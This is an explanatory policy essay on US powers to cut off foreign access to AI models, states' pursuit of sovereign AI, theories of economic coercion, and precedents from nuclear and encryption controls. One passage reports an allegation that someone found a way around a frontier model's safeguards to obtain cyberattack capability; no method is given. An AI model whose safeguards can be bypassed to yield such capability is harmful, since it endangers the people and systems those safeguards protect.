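# US restrictions on AI access, other states' push for their own AI, and the effect on international governance

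## How one country can control another's access to AI

Companies in the United States and China make the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models, and nearly every other country is a customer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75% and China's at 15%. The US government claims the right to decide which foreigners may have technology that could do serious harm. Other governments, including close allies, do not want their hospitals and ministries to depend on its consent. The dispute sharpened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide for 18 days. Critics of such restrictions argue that states that fear losing American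 AI will build their own, and that the US government will then have less say over how the world uses the technology.

### The AI stack and its stopping points

An AI service needs chips, data centres and power, cloud software, a model, and an application that uses the model. Together these layers make up the AI stack. A government or a supplier can interrupt the service at most of these layers, though faster at some than at others.

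At UMC Utrecht, a university hospital in the Netherlands, software collects documents from a patient's record three working days before an outpatient appointment, and a large language model drafts a summary for the doctor. According to the hospital's *AI Applications in use*, the model runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud under a licence the hospital holds. A clinician checks every draft, so if the tool became unavailable, the hospital's anaesthesiology clinic would lose time but could carry on, whereas other uses of AI would be harder to give up.

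American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, *Sovereign AI*, 2025). The US can restrict access to these chips through export controls, legal rules that require a government licence before anyone supplies a technology to foreign destinations or persons. These controls work best before the chips are delivered. US controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). Chips already in a Dutch data centre would keep working, so an embargo would affect Utrecht slowly, as Microsoft ran short of replacements.

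However, the US has begun to control how chips are used after they are sold. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, under which a data centre operator abroad may need a licence to start supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if it uses covered chips it already has. The rule targets Chinese customers, but the same technique could be used against customers from any country.

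The United States cannot cut off Europe's electricity, but high energy prices make a European alternative more expensive to run. The Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* treats energy as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips, and describes Europe as having the world's highest energy prices. Who owns a data centre also matters, because an American company must obey American orders wherever its servers are.

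A cutoff can be quick at the cloud layer. As Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, American providers hold the accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure their customers rely on. His best example is the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had disconnected him, then corrected its testimony after reports that the company had warned the court to cut him off or lose service entirely.

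American cloud companies now sell "sovereign clouds" to calm such fears. Meinhardt and colleagues sort these products by who runs the machines. In the lightest version, the American company still runs them but adds software controls over where data goes. In France, the local ventures Bleu and S3NS run clouds built on Microsoft's and Google's technology. A few customers, mostly in defence and intelligence, get a system on their own premises with no connection to the provider's global network. Only this last design aims to keep working through a cutoff, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems really are. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that Washington could issue one.

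At the model layer, control depends mainly on who holds the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and needs to run. A closed model is available only through its owner's service, so the owner can refuse any request. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, although its users may never get the next version. According to CSET, nine of the ten best open models are Chinese, so a European hospital that wants a model no one can withdraw may well end up with a Chinese one.

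Running AI on a local server does not always protect access to it. Utrecht has another tool, which drafts discharge letters for intensive care and runs on a European server that the hospital manages. If the tool uses a closed model under an American licence, a US order to the model's owner could still end lawful use or stop updates. If it uses a downloaded open-weight model, it would keep running.

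The last layer is the application, where a hospital can prepare most cheaply. An American vendor could withdraw its patient-record software or stop updating it. But a hospital that writes its summarising tool to work with several models can switch when one becomes unavailable, provided another is good enough.

### Three kinds of "kill switch", and access to data

European politicians and American legislators use "kill switch" to mean different things. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, presented a package of proposed laws in June 2026 to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. She meant an access cutoff, a government order that ends foreign users' access to a technology but may let domestic users keep it.

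The following month, two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a shutdown power, meaning legal authority to order a dangerous AI system stopped for everyone. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. A shutdown would cut off an American hospital's access to the model as well as the Dutch hospital's.

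The June order blurred this distinction. Its wording targeted foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost the models too. The official justification also sounded like an argument for shutting the models down for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the claims of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the exposed vulnerabilities minor. If Sacks was right about the danger, it is unclear why the order distinguished between users by nationality.

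A supplier can also limit or withdraw a service without a government order. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite network on its own initiative, as did OpenAI when it shelved Stargate UK, a British data-centre project. Customers can reduce this risk by negotiating exit rights and notice periods in their contracts, but a government order overrides those terms.

Compelling access to data is a separate power. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can make an American provider hand over data it holds abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel a provider to secretly help it surveil non-Americans overseas. In either case the service keeps working, and the customer may never find out. Microsoft disclosed in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had handed over business content belonging to a European customer.

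Virkkunen raised the CLOUD Act in the same press conference as the kill switch, and Chavez criticizes her for treating them as one problem. The criticism seems fair, because the remedies differ. If the hospital alone holds the encryption keys, Microsoft can only hand over encrypted files when it receives a data demand. This protects stored records better than a record the model is reading at that moment. Encryption doesn't keep the service running, however. Utrecht assures patients that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft can see their data, but this doesn't address what happens if the service stops.

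### The two American statutes

Washington's powers to cut off access rest mainly on two laws. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers goods, software and technology. Under its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), exports include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Act also covers shipping an item from one foreign country to another and changing its user within a foreign country. The Commerce Department can require a licence through a general rule or by notifying a single company.

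Such a notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June order was the first to use export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

It is doubtful that the Act reaches that far. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control: the weights, particular dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model. Weights fit the statute best, but remote users never receive them. Outputs might count as controlled technology if, say, they contained information needed for a cyberattack. The case for controlling remote use itself is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has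 treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government would most likely reply that access leaks some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat merely potential access to technology as a release.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled technology. Senator McCormick's office (2025) promoted a Senate measure on the ground that the 2018 Act does not explicitly cover such use. The House bill had not become law by late November. American export powers are therefore firmest over chips and weights and least certain over what Utrecht buys, which is answers over a network. Anthropic still complied within hours, so a hospital can lose its service even when it has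 a good legal argument.

The other law, the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), underlies most U.S. sanctions. It lets the President block almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. In practice, the Treasury names a target, and American companies must stop doing business with it. The government does not have to show that anything was exported, so sanctions suit cloud services better than export controls do. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some of these services. However, the Act exempts "information or informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

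Rudolph (2025), in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How*, suggested that a president could also use the cruder method of threatening the federal contracts of companies that kept serving disfavoured Europeans.

The 2018 Act is relevant to the critics' argument because Congress wrote in it that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. For AI, the question is whether controls also help create those foreign sources.

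### What sovereignty means at each layer

Technology sovereignty is a state's ability to use and govern a technology without another state being able to stop it. Sovereign AI is AI capacity (computing power, models, data or staff) under a state's own control. Both terms are vague unless the writer specifies which layer they refer to, such as computing power or models.

Running a model domestically is a modest step towards AI independence. A ministry or hospital can download an open-weight model, install it on its own servers and use it from day to day without anyone's permission. An interviewee in ICT&health's *How a Swiss hospital use LLMs to make the best of data* says that many hospitals lack the hardware and that running models on site takes skilled staff, which helps explain why they rent. Keeping data in the country is an even weaker step because, as Singh and Sengupta point out, a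 law on where data must be stored does not stop a foreign company from managing it.

Training a model is a much bigger undertaking. Meinhardt and colleagues judge it unfeasible for most countries at the frontier, though Singapore and India have produced smaller models for regional languages. Singh and Sengupta offer a formula for a state's control over models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

M = min(1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC)

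Here x is spending on models and a is how well the country turns money into capacity. D and C are its capacities in data and computing, also from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly they reinforce each other. Because D and C multiply, a country with excellent data and no computing power gains nothing from the last term. This is an assumption, but it illustrates why a national language model can disappoint when the data centre is never built.

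Making advanced chips is even harder. Japan's Rapidus is trying to manufacture them, and France's SiPearl is trying to design them. A state that trains a model on its own soil with its own engineers may still need an American licence to get more processors.

Most analysts therefore don't treat full independence as a serious option. CSET prefers "partial sovereignty", and Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping dependence layer by layer, spreading purchases across suppliers and keeping systems portable. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo drawing on a workshop held five days after the June order, predicts that states will seek assured access to foreign models and some domestic capacity in case they lose that access. Such hedging, in which a state keeps a foreign supplier but pays for a fallback, costs far less than replacing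 the supplier.

### The argument as four claims

The case that restrictions backfire is a chain, and it fails if any link does.

1. Restrictions raise the perceived risk of dependence. Stanford FSI found that the main international reaction to the June order was concern about an American "kill switch", more than about what the models could do. The difficulty lies in separating new fear from old, since Rudolph was already describing European alarm in August 2025.

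2. Higher perceived risk raises demand for independent capacity. It might instead raise demand for better terms. After the order, some members of the G7 group of large democracies reportedly discussed a channel through which trusted partners could regain access, and Chavez infers that allies may want access more than exit. If so, an access assurance, a supplier state's promise not to cut off a partner except under stated conditions, could satisfy them. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a commentary on US policy, suggests that the order may even have led some countries to scale back their own efforts.

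3. Demand turns into capacity. Stanford FSI sees a wide gap between national strategies and the money and expertise behind them. What does get off the ground often runs on American chips or cloud software, so the test is whether it would keep working after a cutoff, and for how long.

4. That capacity weakens US-led governance, meaning Washington's ability to shape the rules for AI abroad through its hold on supply and its leadership among allies. CSET is sceptical: partners can gain autonomy while chips, cloud services and models still tie them to the United States. Chavez expects allies to build in any case, with American technology if Washington accepts limits on its powers and increasingly without it if Washington does not. He adds that some would turn to China. On his account, restrictions matter less for how many data centres other states build than for whose chips and models go into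 them.

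## What theories of economic coercion predict, 1945 to 2025

Economists and political scientists have long studied how countries use trade to gain power over their partners, and how those partners respond. Most of their theories are based on banking and ordinary trade, so they fit AI imperfectly. They are still useful for working out when a country should pay to end its dependence on a supplier and when it should accept that dependence.

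### Hirschman on trade and power

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman rejected the view that trade must be politically harmless because both sides enter it willingly and both gain, a view summarised in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026).

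His argument depends on which side suffers more when trade stops. *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* describes two mechanisms. Through the "influence effect", a dominant state shapes its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partners more than itself, then extracts concessions by threatening to disrupt that trade. Through the "supply effect", a state stockpiles goods and shifts its purchases to reliable partners, which makes it harder to threaten. UMC Utrecht and Microsoft both gain from their contract, but losing one hospital as a customer would barely affect Microsoft.

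Hirschman advised small countries not to let any single great power take too large a share of their trade, and he designed an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade is. The modern version, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. A country that buys everything from one supplier scores 1, and one that buys equally from four suppliers scores 0.25.

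Eichengreen thinks the current reaction to American pressure is what Hirschman's framework would predict, with the targets of the influence effect building supply effects of their own. He points to China's cross-border payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating banks. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticized himself for neglecting this kind of reaction. He argued that a dependent country may work harder to escape than the dominant one works to hold it, because the relationship matters much more to the weaker side.

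Hirschman's framework predicts that a country will try to reduce its dependence, but not by how much, or whether it will do so with a stockpile, a second supplier or a whole new industry.

### Farrell and Newman on chokepoints

Hirschman mostly considered pairs of trading countries. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at the networks that carry money and information around the world. Over time, a few hubs tend to handle most of the traffic in these networks. New members join where most others already are, because a service with more users is more useful to each of them, and the busiest firms also learn fastest. Leaving a hub is then difficult unless many others leave at the same time.

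Their main case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In the early 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Its American and European rivals worried about depending on it, so they founded SWIFT in 1973 as an alternative. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A system that banks built to avoid depending on one supplier had become a hub that governments could use against others, and the same could happen to a shared alternative to American AI built by a group of states.

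A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", and can shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". For AI services, these effects correspond to compelling access to data and cutting off access to the services.

To exploit a hub in its territory, a state also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub's owner orders. The European Union had SWIFT on its soil but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. It used SWIFT against others only when its members agreed unanimously, under American prodding. The United States could make its internet companies hand over data but had no institutions for making them cut off other countries. In 2019, Farrell and Newman therefore expected the United States to use the internet for surveillance but not as a chokepoint.

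The June 2026 order suggests that this second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but a government can use a doubtful power to cut off access for a short time if the company would rather obey than litigate.

The rest of the theory fits advanced chips well, since a few firms dominate and learn from every generation they make. It fits models less well, because a hospital gets much the same summaries from a model whether or not other hospitals use it, whereas a payment network is useless to a bank if no other bank is on it. Farrell and Newman note that oil is hard to weaponize because many suppliers sell it and there is no single point of control. Open-weight models look more like oil than like SWIFT, at least when several good ones are available.

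Farrell and Newman also predicted the backlash. States that fear becoming targets may isolate themselves or try to reshape the network, and the more a privileged state exploits its position, the more they will do so. In 2014, after Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin warned that sanctions were pushing countries to build alternative payment systems. But Farrell and Newman were more concerned about allies, because West European states are the most likely to control important hubs already or to be able to build credible replacements. These states had tolerated American pressure because they gained more from the arrangement than they lost.

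Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that allies will tolerate a good deal of US coercion, then at some point move quickly to reduce their dependence on the United States. They don't say how much coercion it takes, so an ally that remains dependent is only weak evidence against the theory.

### A model of coercion and self-protection

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), first circulated in October 2024, models the backlash against economic coercion mathematically. The model has one dominant state, the hegemon, and many identical smaller countries. Banks in each small country can use the hegemon's global financial service, a domestic one, or both. The global service improves as more banks around the world use it, while each domestic service improves only as more of that country's banks use it.

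Each government first sets taxes, subsidies or restrictions on its own firms, and cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer to accept certain demands or lose access to the hegemon's service. Production and consumption follow. Governments move first because a country cannot build a financial system after being cut off, and the same is true of a data centre.

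A bank accepts the offer if

V − T ≥ V°

where V is its profit with access to the hegemon's service, T is the payment or concession the hegemon demands, and V° is its profit without access. The hegemon's power is the gap between V and V°, and it takes all of it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that V is 100 and V° is 60. The hegemon demands 40 and the bank keeps 60. If access becomes more valuable and V rises to 120, the hegemon demands 60 and the bank still keeps 60. Only an increase in V° makes the country richer.

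This is why governments protect themselves in advance. Any use of the hegemon's service takes business from the home service, which makes the home service worse and lowers V°. In the basic model, each country's best policy is to ban the hegemon's service altogether and subsidize its own, which leaves the hegemon with nobody to coerce.

The result also leaves every country worse off than it would be with no coercion and no protection against it. When one country leaves the global service, the service gets worse for everyone still using it, and the departing government ignores that harm. Its exit can push others to leave too, which the paper calls a "fragmentation doom loop".

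If no hegemon threatened them, governments would still subsidize the home service, at a rate of ξ/(1 + ξ) of its price, where ξ measures how strongly the service improves with use. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is 20%. But they would neither tax nor subsidize the foreign service. A planner who cared about the whole world would subsidize both. In the basic model, then, restrictions on the foreign product are evidence that a government fears coercion, but a subsidy for a domestic industry is not.

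Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that total separation is an extreme outcome, and their general model produces only a tendency towards it. If a country's policies cannot change prices, and no sector becomes more productive as it grows, the best protective policy is to do nothing. The hegemon still extracts concessions, but the government cannot improve its firms' position. The case for protection is therefore strongest where a domestic industry would become much more productive by growing.

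The hegemon can do better by committing in advance to limit its demands. Suppose it promises to take only a small share μ of each bank's profit, so that T = μV. If μ is 10% and V is 100, the bank pays 10 and keeps 90. Its government now wants V to be high, so it lets the bank use the global service. The hegemon collects 10, whereas it would collect nothing if the bank had left. Clayton and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small μ leaves the hegemon better off than no commitment, and the other countries gain as well. They suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization can serve as such commitments.

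For AI, the closest equivalent is an assurance of access. The model assumes that the hegemon keeps its word, which is the main difficulty in practice. The Commerce Department can issue an "is informed" letter without notice, so an informal promise from the department should offer little reassurance.

The June order differs from the model in another respect. In the model, the hegemon threatens a cutoff to get something, but never carries it out because its targets comply or have already left. The June order was an actual cutoff, and its stated purpose was to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. A country might fear that kind of interruption even if Washington never asked it for anything. The model also has only one hegemon, so it doesn't cover the case where a customer's alternative is Chinese.

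#### Why a small alternative can matter

The most useful result for AI policy may be the one about market share. Clayton and colleagues calculate how much the price of a bundle of foreign inputs rises, in effect, when the hegemon withdraws its part:

price multiple = (1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here ω is the hegemon's share of the bundle, and σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another. For financial services, the paper uses σ = 1.78. A hegemon with 90% of the supply can then raise the effective price about 19-fold by withdrawing, and one with 80% can raise it about 8-fold. For goods, the paper uses σ = 6, and the same shares give increases of only about 58% and 38%.

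A rival with a tenth of the market can remove much of the hegemon's power over a small or medium-sized country. The paper concludes that countries could gain a lot of security from a little diversification, as long as they aim it at inputs where one supplier is close to a monopoly. New capacity abroad could therefore deprive Washington of a good deal of leverage even if American firms kept most of the sales.

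The number may not apply to AI, though, because the calculation assumes one small customer whose switching doesn't move world prices.

If Washington cut off many countries at once, as it did in June, they would all turn to the same few alternatives, which might not have the computing power to serve them.

In a follow-up paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger examine whether a hegemon should pressure foreign firms or their governments. A firm considers only how a demand affects itself, so it may agree to something that harms its country, which makes firms easier to coerce. A government can refuse on the country's behalf, but it can also force compliance from firms that the hegemon could not have reached directly.

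### The "Sovereign AI" model

Singh and Sengupta wrote about AI specifically, and from the customer's side. Their 2025 model has a government that divides a budget among data, computing power, models and what they call norms, meaning AI that fits local languages and values. A weighted sum of the four gives a sovereignty score, S. The government also chooses its openness, O, from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full participation in foreign clouds, models and research). It tries to maximize

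W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λrO

The weight α is how much the government cares about sovereignty. The middle term is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as openness increases, with g and k setting its size and shape. The last term is the cost of exposure to foreigners, where r is the cost per unit of openness and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk. (The original uses p for r.) Unless the answer hits one of the limits, the best level of openness is

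O* = (1 − α)g / (λr) − 1/k

If the first fraction equals 1 and k is 4, the government chooses an openness of 0.75. If its sensitivity to risk then doubles, the fraction falls to 0.5 and openness falls to 0.25.

Singh and Sengupta draw two rules from this. A government should divide its spending so that an extra rupee would add the same amount of sovereignty in each of the four areas, and it should open up until the added exposure equals the added benefit. They recommend that India keep importing chips and tools, run sensitive public services on domestic computing, and include exit clauses in contracts. They would rather India adapt models for health or farming than pursue a single frontier model.

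This is sensible advice, but the model is of little help in testing whether restrictions cause states to build their own AI. It doesn't include suppliers' decisions or the probability of a cutoff. Spending and openness are also in separate terms of the equation, so if exposure becomes more harmful, the government becomes less open but spends the same amount on domestic AI. The model predicts more building only if one assumes that a scare raises α, and that assumption is in dispute.

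### When building pays: an illustration

A simpler calculation puts the cutoff risk in directly. Let p be the yearly chance of a cutoff, q the chance that remains after the state has built its own capacity, L the loss from a cutoff and C the yearly cost of the capacity. The state builds if

(p − q) × L > C

The figures below are invented, with L at $40 billion and C at $1 billion.

| Chance of a cutoff (p) | Chance left after building (q) | Expected yearly loss avoided | Yearly cost | Does the state build? |
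|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | $0.4bn | $1bn | No |
| 5% | 0% | $2bn | $1bn | Yes |
| 5% | 3% | $0.8bn | $1bn | No |

Building is worth the money only if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. A frightening event can raise p past that threshold, which is the critics' argument in its simplest form. The last row shows how the argument can fail even when the fear is justified. If the new data centre runs on American chips that Washington can also withhold, building it removes less than half of the state's risk.

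The state has cheaper options than full independence. Suppose that keeping an open-weight model ready on machines it already owns would cost $0.1 billion a year and halve the loss from a cutoff. At a 5% risk of a cutoff, this fallback avoids $1 billion a year in expected losses and nets $0.9 billion. Full independence nets $1 billion if it works perfectly, but loses money if q stays at 3%. At a 1% risk, the fallback still pays for itself, while full independence does not.

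A credible assurance could also persuade the state not to build. If it lowered p from 5% to 2%, even perfect domestic capacity would avoid only $0.8 billion a year in expected losses.

Real governments don't calculate this neatly. Nobody knows p, and L depends heavily on whether a cutoff lasts 18 days or forever. Some ministers will pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. Others want an AI industry for its own sake. A government that values the jobs and skills at more than $0.6 billion a year would build even in the first row, where the cutoff risk is only 1%, so we could learn very little about American export policy from its data centre.

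### What states might do instead

Building their own AI is one of several responses that these theories allow. Weaker states may instead align with their supplier, buying more American technology and supporting American rules in the hope of staying in favour. Farrell and Newman's explanation of why Europeans accepted US sanctions suggests that states will align as long as access benefits them more than the pressure harms them. A few states can retaliate. Hirschman wrote little about retaliation, since Germany's smaller neighbours were hardly capable of it, but Eichengreen notes that China answered American tariffs and export controls with its own controls on critical minerals.

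Hedging looks more attractive for most countries. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that building sovereign AI is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states. They recommend combining measures such as open-weight fallbacks, capacity shared among neighbouring countries and negotiated guarantees of access. There is a precedent for such guarantees in Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came with an agreement between the US and UAE governments. Singh and Sengupta count this as a way to reduce exposure without giving up the benefits of openness.

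These responses can look alike in press releases, because a state that is hedging or bargaining also has good reason to announce a grand plan for independence. Spending and contracts are better evidence of which response a state has chosen. An aligning state renews its American contracts, pays for no fallback and may adopt American controls, although governments also copy one another's policies for other reasons. A hedging state also renews its contracts, but it pays for a second system and tests whether its hospitals can switch to it. A state that is really building its own AI should accept a worse or more expensive domestic service for everyday use and start replacing the layers that Washington controls.

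A state's bargaining motives are easiest to detect after it reaches a deal on access to US AI. If it wanted its own AI mainly as a threat or as insurance against a cutoff, a credible assurance of continued access should make it slow down or cancel. A state that keeps spending at the same rate probably had other reasons to build.

Money that a government committed before June 2026 cannot be a response to the June order, though it may be a response to earlier restrictions. The best evidence of a response would be a break from the previous trend that is larger in countries that lost something important and had no substitute. Purchasing rules deserve more attention than subsidies because governments subsidize promising industries all the time. It is much harder to explain why a health ministry would stop its hospitals from buying a better and cheaper American model unless it feared a cutoff.

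## What happened when the United States restricted earlier technologies, 1946 to 2007

The United States has refused advanced technology to friends and rivals several times since 1945, and enough time has passed to know how the excluded countries responded. Most built something of their own, and the usual lesson drawn is that a country refused something important will build it. But some had decided to build before the restriction or continued after it ended, and the allies that wanted America's best fighter jet went without it.

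### Nuclear weapons

Britain had better grounds for complaint than most customers of American technology because its scientists had helped develop the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war, but Roosevelt died the following April. American officials could not find their copy of the agreement for a while, and it did not bind his successors.

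Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor. The Act banned exchanges with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also imposed strict secrecy on data about making bombs and their explosive material. Anyone who disclosed such data to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison. The Act made no exception for allies, and British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

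Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, but it had begun moving towards one before the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so this is not a clear case of a restriction that backfired. In November 1945, Churchill told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him, according to the British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2022). Ministers approved a plutonium plant the next month, eight months before the Act became law. The formal decision to build a bomb came on 8 January 1947, a week after the Act took effect.

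British ministers had several reasons for wanting a bomb. NATO would not exist for another two years, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee worried that the Americans might withdraw from Europe. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". The government could not afford the project, and *What's the Context?* considers it no coincidence that the spending ministers were missing from the meeting that approved it. Britain would probably have built a bomb under any American policy short of full partnership. The Act made the work slower and more expensive, because British scientists had to rediscover what their American colleagues already knew.

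An American offer in 1949 supports this reading. The United States offered to make bombs available for British use, years before Britain could produce its own, if Britain cut back its programme. Britain refused, arguing that a first-class power could not depend on others for such a weapon. As a compromise, it proposed to limit its programme in return for American bombs, but the talks collapsed after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, one of its bomb scientists, as a Soviet spy.

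The cost of all this is hard to establish. In Hansard (1952), the record of parliamentary debates, one member complained that the government had spent well over £100 million on atomic research without telling Parliament. Another replied that £100 million appeared in that year's published estimates. Hansard (1957) gives an official figure of about £340 million for the five years to March 1958. That figure excludes some secret sums and covers atomic energy generally, so it is only a rough guide to what the weapons cost.

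Britain tested an atomic bomb less than six years after formally deciding to build one. Four weeks later, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, leaving Britain behind again. Britain did not successfully test its own until November 1957, five years later.

This effort eventually got Britain back into partnership with the United States. The law as amended in 1958, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, let the President share weapons data only with a nation that had already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". It therefore rewarded work that the 1946 Act had made difficult. In his *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958), President Eisenhower noted that Britain had made such progress. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958), he repeated his view that it was extremely wasteful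 for allies to spend talent and money on problems their friends had already solved. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener on pooling research.

Britain then chose to depend on the United States again. Harold Macmillan's government announced a 1959 amendment (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo-American Agreement*) that let Britain buy American weapon components other than warheads, and Britain later bought American submarine missiles. France did not get comparable terms. It tested its own bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, though President de Gaulle had wider reasons to distance France from Washington.

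For most other countries, the United States and its partners eventually replaced refusal with a bargain. Under the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But nearly every other state has joined, a much better record than secrecy alone achieved with Britain and France. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the treaty as a possible model for AI. The treaty depends on inspectors being able to find plutonium and enrichment plants, which are large and hard to hide.

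### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but needed a licence to export most products with keys longer than 40 bits, a limit later raised to 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to test every 40-bit key and a little over two years to test every 56-bit key. It would take about 10²² years to test every 128-bit key, a length Americans could use at home.

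From 1996 the Clinton administration allowed exports of encryption products of any strength if they included "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to get the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the policy was partly aimed at Americans. There were no limits on encryption within the United States, but most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so an export rule could influence what they sold at home. An Economist editorial in The Straits Times, *AI has granted America vast new powers*, raises a similar suspicion about the June 2026 order, that Washington wanted the models turned off for everyone and targeted foreigners to achieve that.

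Some companies made two versions of their web browsers. The version for foreigners used weak encryption and switched to strong encryption only when the user connected to an approved bank or, from 1999, to certain merchants, insurers and health organisations.

Foreign programmers also developed their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a 1999 survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, found that development was spreading to more countries. The survey counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). US export restrictions did not cause all of this development. The internet was growing fast, and foreign programmers would have written a good deal of encryption software without them.

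American companies said that the encryption controls cost them sales and helped foreign competitors. The U.S. Commerce Department accepted that more countries could now make sophisticated products, but thought the controls could still be "very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Each side had an interest in its answer, but both could be right, because anyone abroad who cared about strong encryption could get it, while millions of people who used the browser they were given got weak encryption.

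Export rules could not contain knowledge of strong encryption. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* cites strong methods developed abroad, such as IDEA from Switzerland and GOST from the Soviet Union. In the mid-1990s, supporters of the American encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

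In January 2000 Washington largely gave up restricting encryption exports. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review. That October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) eased the rules further. A government question-and-answer sheet, *Encryption Policy* (2000), describes immediate export to the European Union and eight other countries, and compares the new American rules with ones the EU had recently issued. By then, strict American rules would mostly have shifted sales to European companies.

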